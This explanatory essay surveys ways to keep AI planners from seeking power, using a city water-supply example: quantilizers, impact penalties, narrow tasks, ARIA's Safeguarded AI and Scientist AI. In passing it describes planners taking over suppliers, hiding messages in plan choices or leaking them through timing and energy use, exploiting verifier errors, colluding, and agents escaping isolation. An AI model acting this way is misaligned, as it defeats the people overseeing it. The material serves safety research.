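Dalrymple, who proposed the cap, warned that the easiest plan to find may involve an unacceptable degree of power-seeking. Suppose the search tries short plans first. A schedule for 60 pumps takes thousands of instructions, but "buy the three regional suppliers and have them keep the city supplied" fits on one line, so the search finds the purchase plan first and stops.

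### Agents that accept anything good enough

An agent that accepts any option above a threshold is a *satisficer*. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that we should expect such agents to be as dangerous as those that seek the highest score. An agent that maximises a score *U* can expect to do at least as well by that score as one that satisfices:

E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U].

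If a good strategy is hard to work out, a satisficer may reach its threshold more easily by turning itself into a maximiser or building one. The water planner could hand the whole network to an AI contractor with instructions to make the supply as reliable as possible. The contractor's objective has no cap, so it would bring back the incentives that the planner's cap removed. One reader of Armstrong's post added that such a helper might keep gathering resources after the satisficer's goal was met.

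Another reader gave an example in which becoming a maximiser is the only way to succeed. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The contestant gets 8 after losing a coin toss, but after winning it is offered 9 and can refuse them to get 10. A contestant who accepts anything good enough will take the 9, so the expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. Committing to hold out for the most raises it to 9. The problem disappears if the contestant chooses a complete strategy at the start, because that strategy can include refusing the 9. A city avoids the problem in the same way if its planner chooses a full policy in January.

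Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer would accept delegation to a maximiser, a weaker claim than the title suggests. If the ordinary plan also reaches the threshold, the planner has no reason to prefer delegating to the maximiser. Armstrong granted in the discussion that an agent with two satisfactory options is indifferent and needs a tie-breaker, and later came to see this gap as the real problem with satisficers. Someone else suggested that a satisficer would keep its demands modest because a takeover provokes opposition. That works only if the opposition could push the chance of success below the threshold, and a takeover that succeeds 99.7% of the time is comfortably above it.

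A random tie-breaker doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example, the four water sources score 10, 7, 4 and 1 in an unknown order. If the planner chooses at random among those that score at least 3, the river qualifies in 18 of the 24 possible orders and is then chosen one time in three, so the planner picks it one time in four overall. It picks a well three times in four, as often as a planner that always takes the best source. Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers in general share this tendency towards the larger set of options. If most of the acceptable plans involve influence, a random choice will usually pick one of them. The city therefore needs some control over which plans the planner chooses among.

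### Drawing from the plans an engineer might propose

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to get that control. A *quantilizer* works in four steps:

1. Start from a base distribution, such as the plans a competent engineer might propose, each weighted by how likely the engineer is to propose it.
2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*, measured by probability.
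4. Draw one of these plans at random, in proportion to the original weights.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the engineer. As *q* shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the best plan the engineer could propose. With *q* at 0.01, the result is roughly what the city would get by collecting plans from 10,000 engineers and picking one of the best 100 at random.

The plans that survive step 3 make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, so step 4 multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. (A plan on the borderline may count only in part, which makes its probability smaller.) All other plans drop to zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If harm is never negative, it follows that

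expected harm = sum of (new probability × harm) ≤ sum of (base probability ÷ q × harm) = expected harm of the base distribution ÷ q.

Suppose one in a million plans by engineers would lead to a disaster. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer's risk of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan is among the top 1%.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is. It covers the village wells even if the specification and the world model both omit them, so it protects against both loopholes and model errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, adds that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

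In the covariance formula, the bound means that *w*, the strength of selection in favour of a plan, can't exceed 1/q. The selected plan's error rate is then at most the average error rate divided by *q*. In the forty-fold example, where 1% of all plans were influential and the search for high scores led to an error rate of 8%, a quantilizer would set these limits:

| q | Largest possible share of influential plans | Largest possible error rate |
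|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10% |

At 0.01 the limit is worthless in this example, because influential plans are common enough to fill the whole top fraction.

Quantilizers work well with capped scores. If 60% of engineers' plans reach the cap, the city can pick one of those plans at random. This amounts to setting *q* at 0.6, so no risk rises by more than two-thirds. MIRI also offers an answer to Armstrong: a quantilizer will rarely hand its job to a maximiser if plans that do so are rare in the base distribution. That answer gets weaker as engineers hand more of their work to AI agents, since the base distribution will then include such plans.

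### Where the bound fails

The derivation assumed that harm is never negative, so that hidden benefits can't cancel hidden harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. Suppose half of the engineers' plans have an unmeasured benefit worth 10 points and the other half have an equal unmeasured harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful half score higher, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 will choose only from those and lose 10 points every time. If hidden benefits can be any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

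Carey also explains why a quantilizer is safer than a more common compromise, which is to maximise the score plus a bonus for resembling human behaviour. This maximiser can put all its probability on a single plan that people almost never choose, so its losses have no limit.

Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human attempts beat maximisers on all three simulated tasks, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its reward measured how far it leaned, and an agent trained to maximise the reward leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 was clearly better than imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory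 gave any guarantee. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

Repeated use is a more serious problem for a city. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose engineers buy outside water rights in 5% of months, and taking over the market would require a purchase in each of 12 consecutive months. If the months are independent, the chance of the engineers doing this in a given year is about 2 in 10 quadrillion. A quantilizer that chooses each month's plan separately, with *q* at 0.1, could buy rights in up to 50% of months. At that rate, the chance of 12 purchases in a row is 1 in 4,096. The city could avoid this by quantilizing once over whole-year policies, but short deadlines and monthly approvals, which help in other ways, encourage it to choose plans monthly.

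A quantilizer also needs a base distribution to draw plans from. In a newsletter discussion, a contributor at Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. One rough method is to train a model to imitate engineers, draw 100 plans from it and keep the best. The chance that a given plan turns up in 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance in one, so the bound still holds, but relative to the model's plans instead of the engineers'. If real engineers would propose a disastrous plan once in a million times and the model does so once in ten thousand, the limit on the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. A few thousand examples of engineers' work could not reveal the difference.

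### Penalties for changing the world

A planner could choose the plan that changes the world least instead of picking one at random. Dalrymple proposed a penalty on how far the world diverges from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted. This works better with a cap, because even a tiny penalty decides between plans that tie at the cap.

A tiny penalty for diverging from the forecast can also create a new incentive. Suppose farmers are forecast to use 40 million litres a month, but a dry spring makes them want 55 million. If the planner leaves them alone, their use will diverge from the forecast by 15 million litres. The planner can avoid the penalty by holding them to 40 million. In Dalrymple's words, the default incentive is to "take control over irrelevant variables" so that they go as expected.

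Dalrymple's remedy is to give the world model a lot of Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour and have the planner minimise the largest possible divergence. Suppose the model gives only a range for the farmers' use, from 30 to 60 million litres. If the planner leaves them alone, they do what they would have done anyway, so the divergence is zero in every case. If it pays them to use exactly 40 million, the divergence could be as much as 20 million, because they might otherwise have used 60. The planner therefore does best by not interfering.

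This depends on comparing the two worlds separately for each way the farmers might behave. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with a single forecast of 40 million litres, leaving the farmers alone could produce a divergence of 20 million litres, and the planner can still do better by locking their pumps at 40 million, which works whatever the farmers want. Under this version of the penalty, a planner that is uncertain about people has no incentive to persuade them but still has an incentive to restrain them.

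One reader of the proposal asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, and how an AI system could avoid interfering and still get anything done. Every useful action has side effects that multiply. Repairing a water main delays traffic, and within months the lives of thousands of people are slightly different. If the measure of divergence counted every detail, all plans would score as enormous changes. Somebody could instead list a few quantities to count, but they could leave out the village wells, just as the specification did.

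Another reader suggested *path-specific objectives*. The planner calculates its score in a version of the model that holds chosen variables at their forecast values, whatever the plan would do to them. If a takeover makes the supply more reliable only because farmers use less, the calculation still sets their use at 40 million litres, so the takeover doesn't raise the score. The planner therefore has no incentive to control the farmers, hold them to the forecast or protect them. The method suits things a planner should not manipulate, such as votes in the regional parliament, but not the wells, which the city wants the planner to look after.

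*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes another way to measure change, based on the agent's own abilities. The agent is rewarded for its task and penalised for changing how well it could do a range of other tasks. Control of the region's suppliers would make the water planner better at almost anything involving water, so the penalty would apply directly to gaining influence. In small grid worlds, the method produced cautious, effective behaviour even when the other tasks were random, and it also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. But Turner does not claim that it reliably keeps agents from seeking power. In a city, how well it worked would also depend on whether the world model correctly predicts what the planner could do after each plan.

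### Leaving the planner nothing to choose

If a million plans reach the cap, the planner's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information, since 2^20 is about a million. A planner with aims of its own could use that freedom to pick a plan that serves those aims, or to hide a message in its details.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring proof that a solution is correct and proof that it is the *only* solution. The planner can then either give the single right answer or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of choice. To make a water plan unique, the city would have to add tie-breaking rules, such as "the cheapest plan that reaches the cap, and if several cost the same, the first in alphabetical order". Proving that no cheaper plan exists is usually much harder than finding a good one.

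When only one plan can satisfy the rule, the planner has no choice about which plan to propose. This protects well against a hostile planner, but it can make accidental errors worse. If the cheapest plan looks cheap because the model underestimates how far the aquifer will fall, the proof of uniqueness guarantees that the city gets that plan, whereas a quantilizer would probably have chosen a different one.

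Ammann also allows a weaker version, which limits the information in the choice instead of eliminating it. This can be combined with sampling. Suppose a separate program draws ten plans at random from the engineer's distribution, and the planner may only pick one of them, a choice that carries about 3.3 bits of information. If the check is wrong about 0.2% of plans, the chance that any of the ten contains a hidden harm is at most 2%. This holds even if the planner can identify plans that would wrongly pass the check and always picks one when it is available. Limiting the bits doesn't provide this protection if the planner writes the ten candidates itself.

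The limit also has to cover every channel. A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that an AI system could leak information through its response time or energy use, and that small amounts add up over many uses. Another asked what share of economically valuable work would allow proofs of correctness and uniqueness.

### When safe plans are rare

These methods assume that some safe plans reach the cap. Ngo and Yudkowsky, who disagree about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, debated a more pessimistic view in September 2021. In Shah's (2022) summary, Yudkowsky argues that AI systems will have to produce plans with enormous effects, either because someone uses them to prevent a catastrophe or because they cause one. He argues that such plans are by nature "consequentialist", or directed at bringing about outcomes. A speaker in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*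 applies the same idea to a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, and says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources.

If this is right, the danger is in the plans and would remain even if the planner wanted nothing. Ngo suggested that AI systems might solve intellectual problems without trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He also argued that weakening the system would not solve the problem, because it must still be able to do the job.

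Ngo replied that a system could be good at understanding the world without being good at pursuing goals in it. Evolution trained humans to survive and compete, so they have long-term memory, self-awareness and strong motives. An AI system trained to answer questions, or to run experiments lasting a few hours, might become far better than people at science and still lose track of what it was doing within a month. Ngo also thought that the ability to influence the world comes in degrees, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than which underlying abilities a task requires, and gave the example of a system that is very good at driving red cars, which is very close to one that can drive blue cars. Yudkowsky accepted that a machine for proving theorems might be much safer, but knew of no way to save the world with theorems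 alone.

Much of Ngo's reply is about the planner, and it gives good reason to doubt that every capable system will seek influence for itself. It helps less with a plan that people intend to carry out, since a takeover drains the village wells no matter who thought of it. Ngo's point about degrees does apply to plans, because finding leaks in the city's pipes takes very little influence, while ending water shortages across a region may take a great deal.

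For a quantilizer, the factor 1/*q* limits success as well as harm. Suppose the city asks for an end to shortages in the whole region within a year, and only one in a million of the engineers' plans would achieve this with the required probability. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will propose such a plan at most once in ten thousand tries. To do so reliably, it needs a *q* of one in a million. But if a harm has a base risk of one in a million, the upper limit on its probability is then 100%, which gives no protection. If 95% of the plans that work involve taking over the suppliers, this quantilizer will propose a takeover 95% of the time.

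The claim that most successful plans acquire resources is an intuition about hypothetical plans that nobody has counted. It could also hold for curing cancer but not for running a city's pumps. It hardly matters for the ordinary water task, where 60% of engineers' plans reach the cap. For the regional task, the city would have to deliberately find the 5% of successful plans that aren't takeovers, using a clause that excludes takeovers or a penalty that ranks them last. It would then be searching hard through rare plans for ones that look safe in the world model, and the 1/q bound would no longer limit how often the model is wrong about those plans.

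## How much useful work can be done with narrow tasks?

Bounded objectives are better suited to maintaining one city's water supply than to ending water shortages across a region. Their practical value therefore depends on how much of the work people want powerful AI systems to do is as narrow as the first task.

### Limiting the goal and limiting the means

A *narrow task* is one whose permitted actions and relevant effects lie in a limited, well-understood domain. This is different from a bounded objective, which limits how much a planner can gain. A planner can have a capped score and every means of reaching it, or an open-ended score and very few means. For the water planner, the combinations work out as follows:

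| | May only run the city's pumps and schedule repairs | May also spend money and sign contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Score capped at a 98% chance of success | An ordinary plan earns full credit, and a takeover isn't possible | An ordinary plan earns full credit, but a takeover earns just as much |
| Score rises with every litre delivered | The planner gains by running the pumps as hard as the check allows | The planner gains by taking over suppliers |

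A cap weakens premise 1 by making extra influence worthless. If the task is also narrow, plans stay within situations where engineers have tested the model, which weakens premise 2. Narrow tasks also make loopholes easier to close, because people can list the possible harms of a pumping schedule more completely than those of a water company's dealings with a whole region.

The definition mentions effects as well as actions because restricting a planner's actions may not be enough to make its task narrow. For example, if the city's deep aquifer extends under the next valley, a planner that controls only pumps could still empty the village wells.

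### Keeping plans where engineers have tested the model

One way to keep a task narrow is to limit the planner's actions directly. The control software accepts only commands on an approved list, and the planner has no bank account or authority to sign anything. These limits hold even if the world model is wrong about prices or farmers, but only if the planner can't get around them. OpenAI wrongly assumed that its isolated agents couldn't get around their limits in July 2026.

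The other way is to add the model's range of validity to the specification. For example, a clause could require pumping from the deep aquifer to stay between 1 and 3 million litres a day, the range in the city's records. The verifier would then reject a plan to pump 20 million litres a day, even if the model predicted no harm.

A stricter clause could limit the share of a plan's steps spent in each condition, for example to at most twice that condition's share of the historical record. The mismatch factor c₁ in Ross and Bagnell's bound would then be at most 2, so a model that erred on 0.1% of recorded steps should err on at most 0.2% of the plan's steps. In the earlier example, heavy use of the aquifer made up 1% of the record but 20 of the plan's 100 steps. The clause would allow only 2 such steps, reducing the expected number of model errors from about 1.04 to 0.15.

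However, the verifier relies on the world model to predict whether a plan will stay in range. If the model leaves out the farmers' new wells, it may predict a familiar water level for a plan that leads to an unfamiliar one. The clause also covers only the conditions somebody chose to record. For example, a limit on volumes wouldn't have stopped the switch to corrosive well water, because the volumes were ordinary.

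These restrictions make the city's own supply only 1.3 percentage points less reliable than it would be after a takeover, but they may rule out every plan for the regional task.

### Which kinds of work qualify

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development as good candidates for guaranteed safe AI. Other candidates are verified hardware, bug-free replacements for existing software, and the protection of infrastructure such as water and transport. Chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. Problems that depend on what individual people do are also a poor fit, unless their behaviour averages out.

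Averaging over many households can make their total water use predictable. Suppose 100,000 households use 400 litres a day each, with a standard deviation of 200 litres. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is only about 0.16% of the total. A judge's ruling on water rights is a single decision, so there is nothing to average. Averaging also doesn't help when farmers all hear of the same takeover and start drilling, because their decisions are no longer independent.

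Critics doubt that the remaining narrow tasks are enough. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, doubts that anyone will be able to prove a DNA synthesiser safe or firmly rule out injuries from drones, and he concludes that guarantees against loss of control are even less likely. Ammann replies that each application may be narrow, but the method for producing them is general, so many applications together could have a wide reach. Some could also reduce dangers from AI systems outside the scheme, for instance by making critical software much harder to break into.

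Nobody has measured what share of valuable work qualifies. The Ammann thesis for ARIA looks for applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but that figure is not an estimate of the share. The thesis aims lower in some harder fields, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where it seeks scientific models that people can audit and combine rather than certified autonomous action. It suggests that verification for these models may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

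Some work remains open-ended no matter how many narrow applications are built. Negotiation, management and political advice all depend on how particular people respond, and a planner would gain much of its influence through these activities. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most practical where the argument about influence applies least. That is good for the safety of those applications, but it leaves much of the original problem to other methods.

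### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the approach on real systems. According to Ammann, the original thesis of early 2024 had two aims. The first was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that demonstration to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

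The decision to stop funding specialised AI systems came in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme would more likely than not have chosen no team, because general models were catching up anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the modelling and verification tools.

ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment. This matters more for the water example than the first cancellation. According to the page for the programme that Ammann now directs, these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but it says rapid progress had proved this assumption wrong. The 2026 thesis adds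 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The first applications of ARIA's programme are in cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter, but proofs for larger systems took too much labour. ARIA hopes AI will reduce that labour. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Such software could also help enforce narrow tasks by making it harder for a planner to reach systems outside its permitted domain.

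ARIA did not cite a failed world model or a planner that evaded a verifier among its reasons, and it said it believed in the vision as strongly as before. The decision therefore doesn't show whether the argument about loopholes is right, but it does mean the programme will produce less evidence about physical systems. ARIA let the first-phase projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and its thesis still includes the aim of moving into energy, transport and similar fields as the tools improve.

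### Large projects from small tasks

Narrow tasks would be far more useful if people could combine them into large projects. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of specialised AI services could provide the abilities people expect from a single general agent. In engineering, which already divides work this way, one component might turn a client's wishes into a rough concept, another might turn the concept into a technical specification, and a third might generate, simulate and score designs. None of them has the task of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world.

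Drexler adds that developers select components for doing their tasks well, and that selection should work against off-task activity because it wastes resources. This is a good reason not to expect a pump scheduler to engage in unrelated activity such as politics. It is less reassuring about influence that helps with the task, since selection would favor that.

Drexler also shows how to remove one incentive to manipulate people. Suppose an adviser can recommend repairs worth 100 points, which the city would accept half the time, or a more appealing project worth 80, which it would accept 90% of the time. An adviser scored on results would recommend the appealing project, because its expected score is 72, compared with 50 for the repairs. If the score instead assumes that the city follows the advice, the repairs score 100 and the project 80, so the adviser recommends the repairs and gains nothing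 by being more persuasive. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems that tell clients what they want to hear.

The main objection concerns whatever chooses and combines the tasks. Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a system overseeing many services would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow its plans for a very long time. If this system had its own goal, it could use the bounded services to pursue that goal. Companies would also have an incentive to remove people from the process once human involvement no longer improved the results, and might then give the whole system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

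Narrow tasks can add up to a broad one, as the water market example shows. The city has often bought 2% of the water rights on sale, and the model predicts such a purchase well. A coordinator could order 20 of these purchases from separate services, each with a capped score and a short deadline. Every task would pass its own check, but together they would buy 40% of the rights, a situation the model has never covered. The verifier therefore has to check the combined purchases, which brings back the original difficulty.

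People could coordinate the services themselves, or engineers could divide the coordinator into bounded services too. Ngo replies that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write about Drexler's ideas, for instance, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it along the way. Services powerful enough to handle such work are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. This is a prediction about future systems, and it matters less to a public water company than to firms racing each other.

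Dalrymple proposed verifying the coordinator as well. Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple sketched a top-level policy that plans in broad outline and hands detailed work to narrow policies with very short time limits. But the top-level policy might itself run for decades. In the earlier example, taking over the water suppliers paid off after 360 days, so a deadline that long would give almost no protection. Safety would depend on the specification and the world model. One reader noted that anything able to find such a policy would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem meant to guarantee its safety. Dalrymple has since described the draft as largely outdated.

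### A powerful component without goals

Another approach is to remove goals from the most powerful component. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but doesn't try to influence them. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

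Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system risks escaping human control only if it combines intelligence, *affordances* (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is intelligent, but it has greatly restricted affordances and is supposed to have no goals. A narrow agent has goals but limited intelligence, for example because its developers trained it on data for a single task. Developers can also limit its actions to its specialty, such as driving a car. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe enough to use if their capabilities are limited enough, but warn that several could collude. They suggest having Scientist AI check a narrow agent's proposed actions for possible harm.

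Drexler limits a service's task rather than its knowledge. Translation, for example, is a narrow task, but broad knowledge of the world helps a translator do it. The water planner may need to know a great deal about weather and chemistry, so limiting its actions is probably more practical than limiting what it knows.

Scientist AI doesn't produce a water plan on its own. Somebody could repeatedly ask it what a planner would do to reach a goal and have another program carry out the answers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this would turn it into an agent. The other program would then be doing the search. If it looked for plans with high scores and low predicted harm, it could select plans that only look good because of errors in the predictions, as with any other world model.

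### What a disinterested predictor would guarantee

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the predictive part into a formal safety argument. The training data distinguish facts from people's statements, so "the mayor said the reservoir is full" doesn't count as a measurement of the reservoir. The Predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from these data and a set of starting assumptions.

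Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means it can't reward a Predictor for what its published answers cause. Suppose a forecast of water shortages makes residents hoard water, which then causes a shortage. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true after publication, training could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Under the proposed method, the Predictor can still predict the hoarding but isn't rewarded for causing it.

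A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers would together add more than an allowed amount of risk. The main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, the possible Predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The bound has the same form as a quantilizer's, with C in place of 1/*q*. A city can choose *q*, but in practice nobody can directly compute C or R.

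The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot has to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each of these errors, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors may well share a cause. For example, a Predictor that had wrongly learned that purchases never affect water prices could underestimate the harm of every purchase, so 10,000 errors might be almost as likely as one.

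The safety argument rests on several assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are very rare at every level of fit, and training doesn't make them much more common.
- Training contains no reward for the effects of answers, and the surrounding program makes its choices by explicit criteria that people audit.
- Nobody has designed the data or starting assumptions to steer the Predictor towards harm.
- An ideal Predictor behind the same guardrail would keep the total added risk within the limit.

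Checking each answer separately does not guarantee the last assumption. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that adds 0.1 or more to the log-odds of harm, where the odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. As with the 20 small purchases, twenty answers that add 0.09 each would all pass, but together they would raise a 1% risk to almost 6%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail divide a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

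The paper explicitly leaves out misuse of an honest Predictor, interactions among several Predictors, and the safety of agents built around one. It only partly addresses the possibility that a Predictor contains knowledge it can't express in words. Its accuracy results apply in the limit of ample data and computing power, and it sets out requirements for sorting facts from statements but doesn't provide a finished method. Designers must also choose which harm to guard against. If they don't specify harm to the village wells, the guardrail could still allow a plan that drains them.

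The guarantee in *Safety from Honesty* also excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data, and it is relative to what the data support rather than to what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and controls on operation. A disinterested Predictor would have no incentive to hide the danger of buying 40% of the region's water rights. But if the data contain only small purchases, it may be unable to predict how farmers would respond. The city would then depend on the Predictor's estimate to reflect that uncertainty and on the guardrail to reject the purchase because of it.
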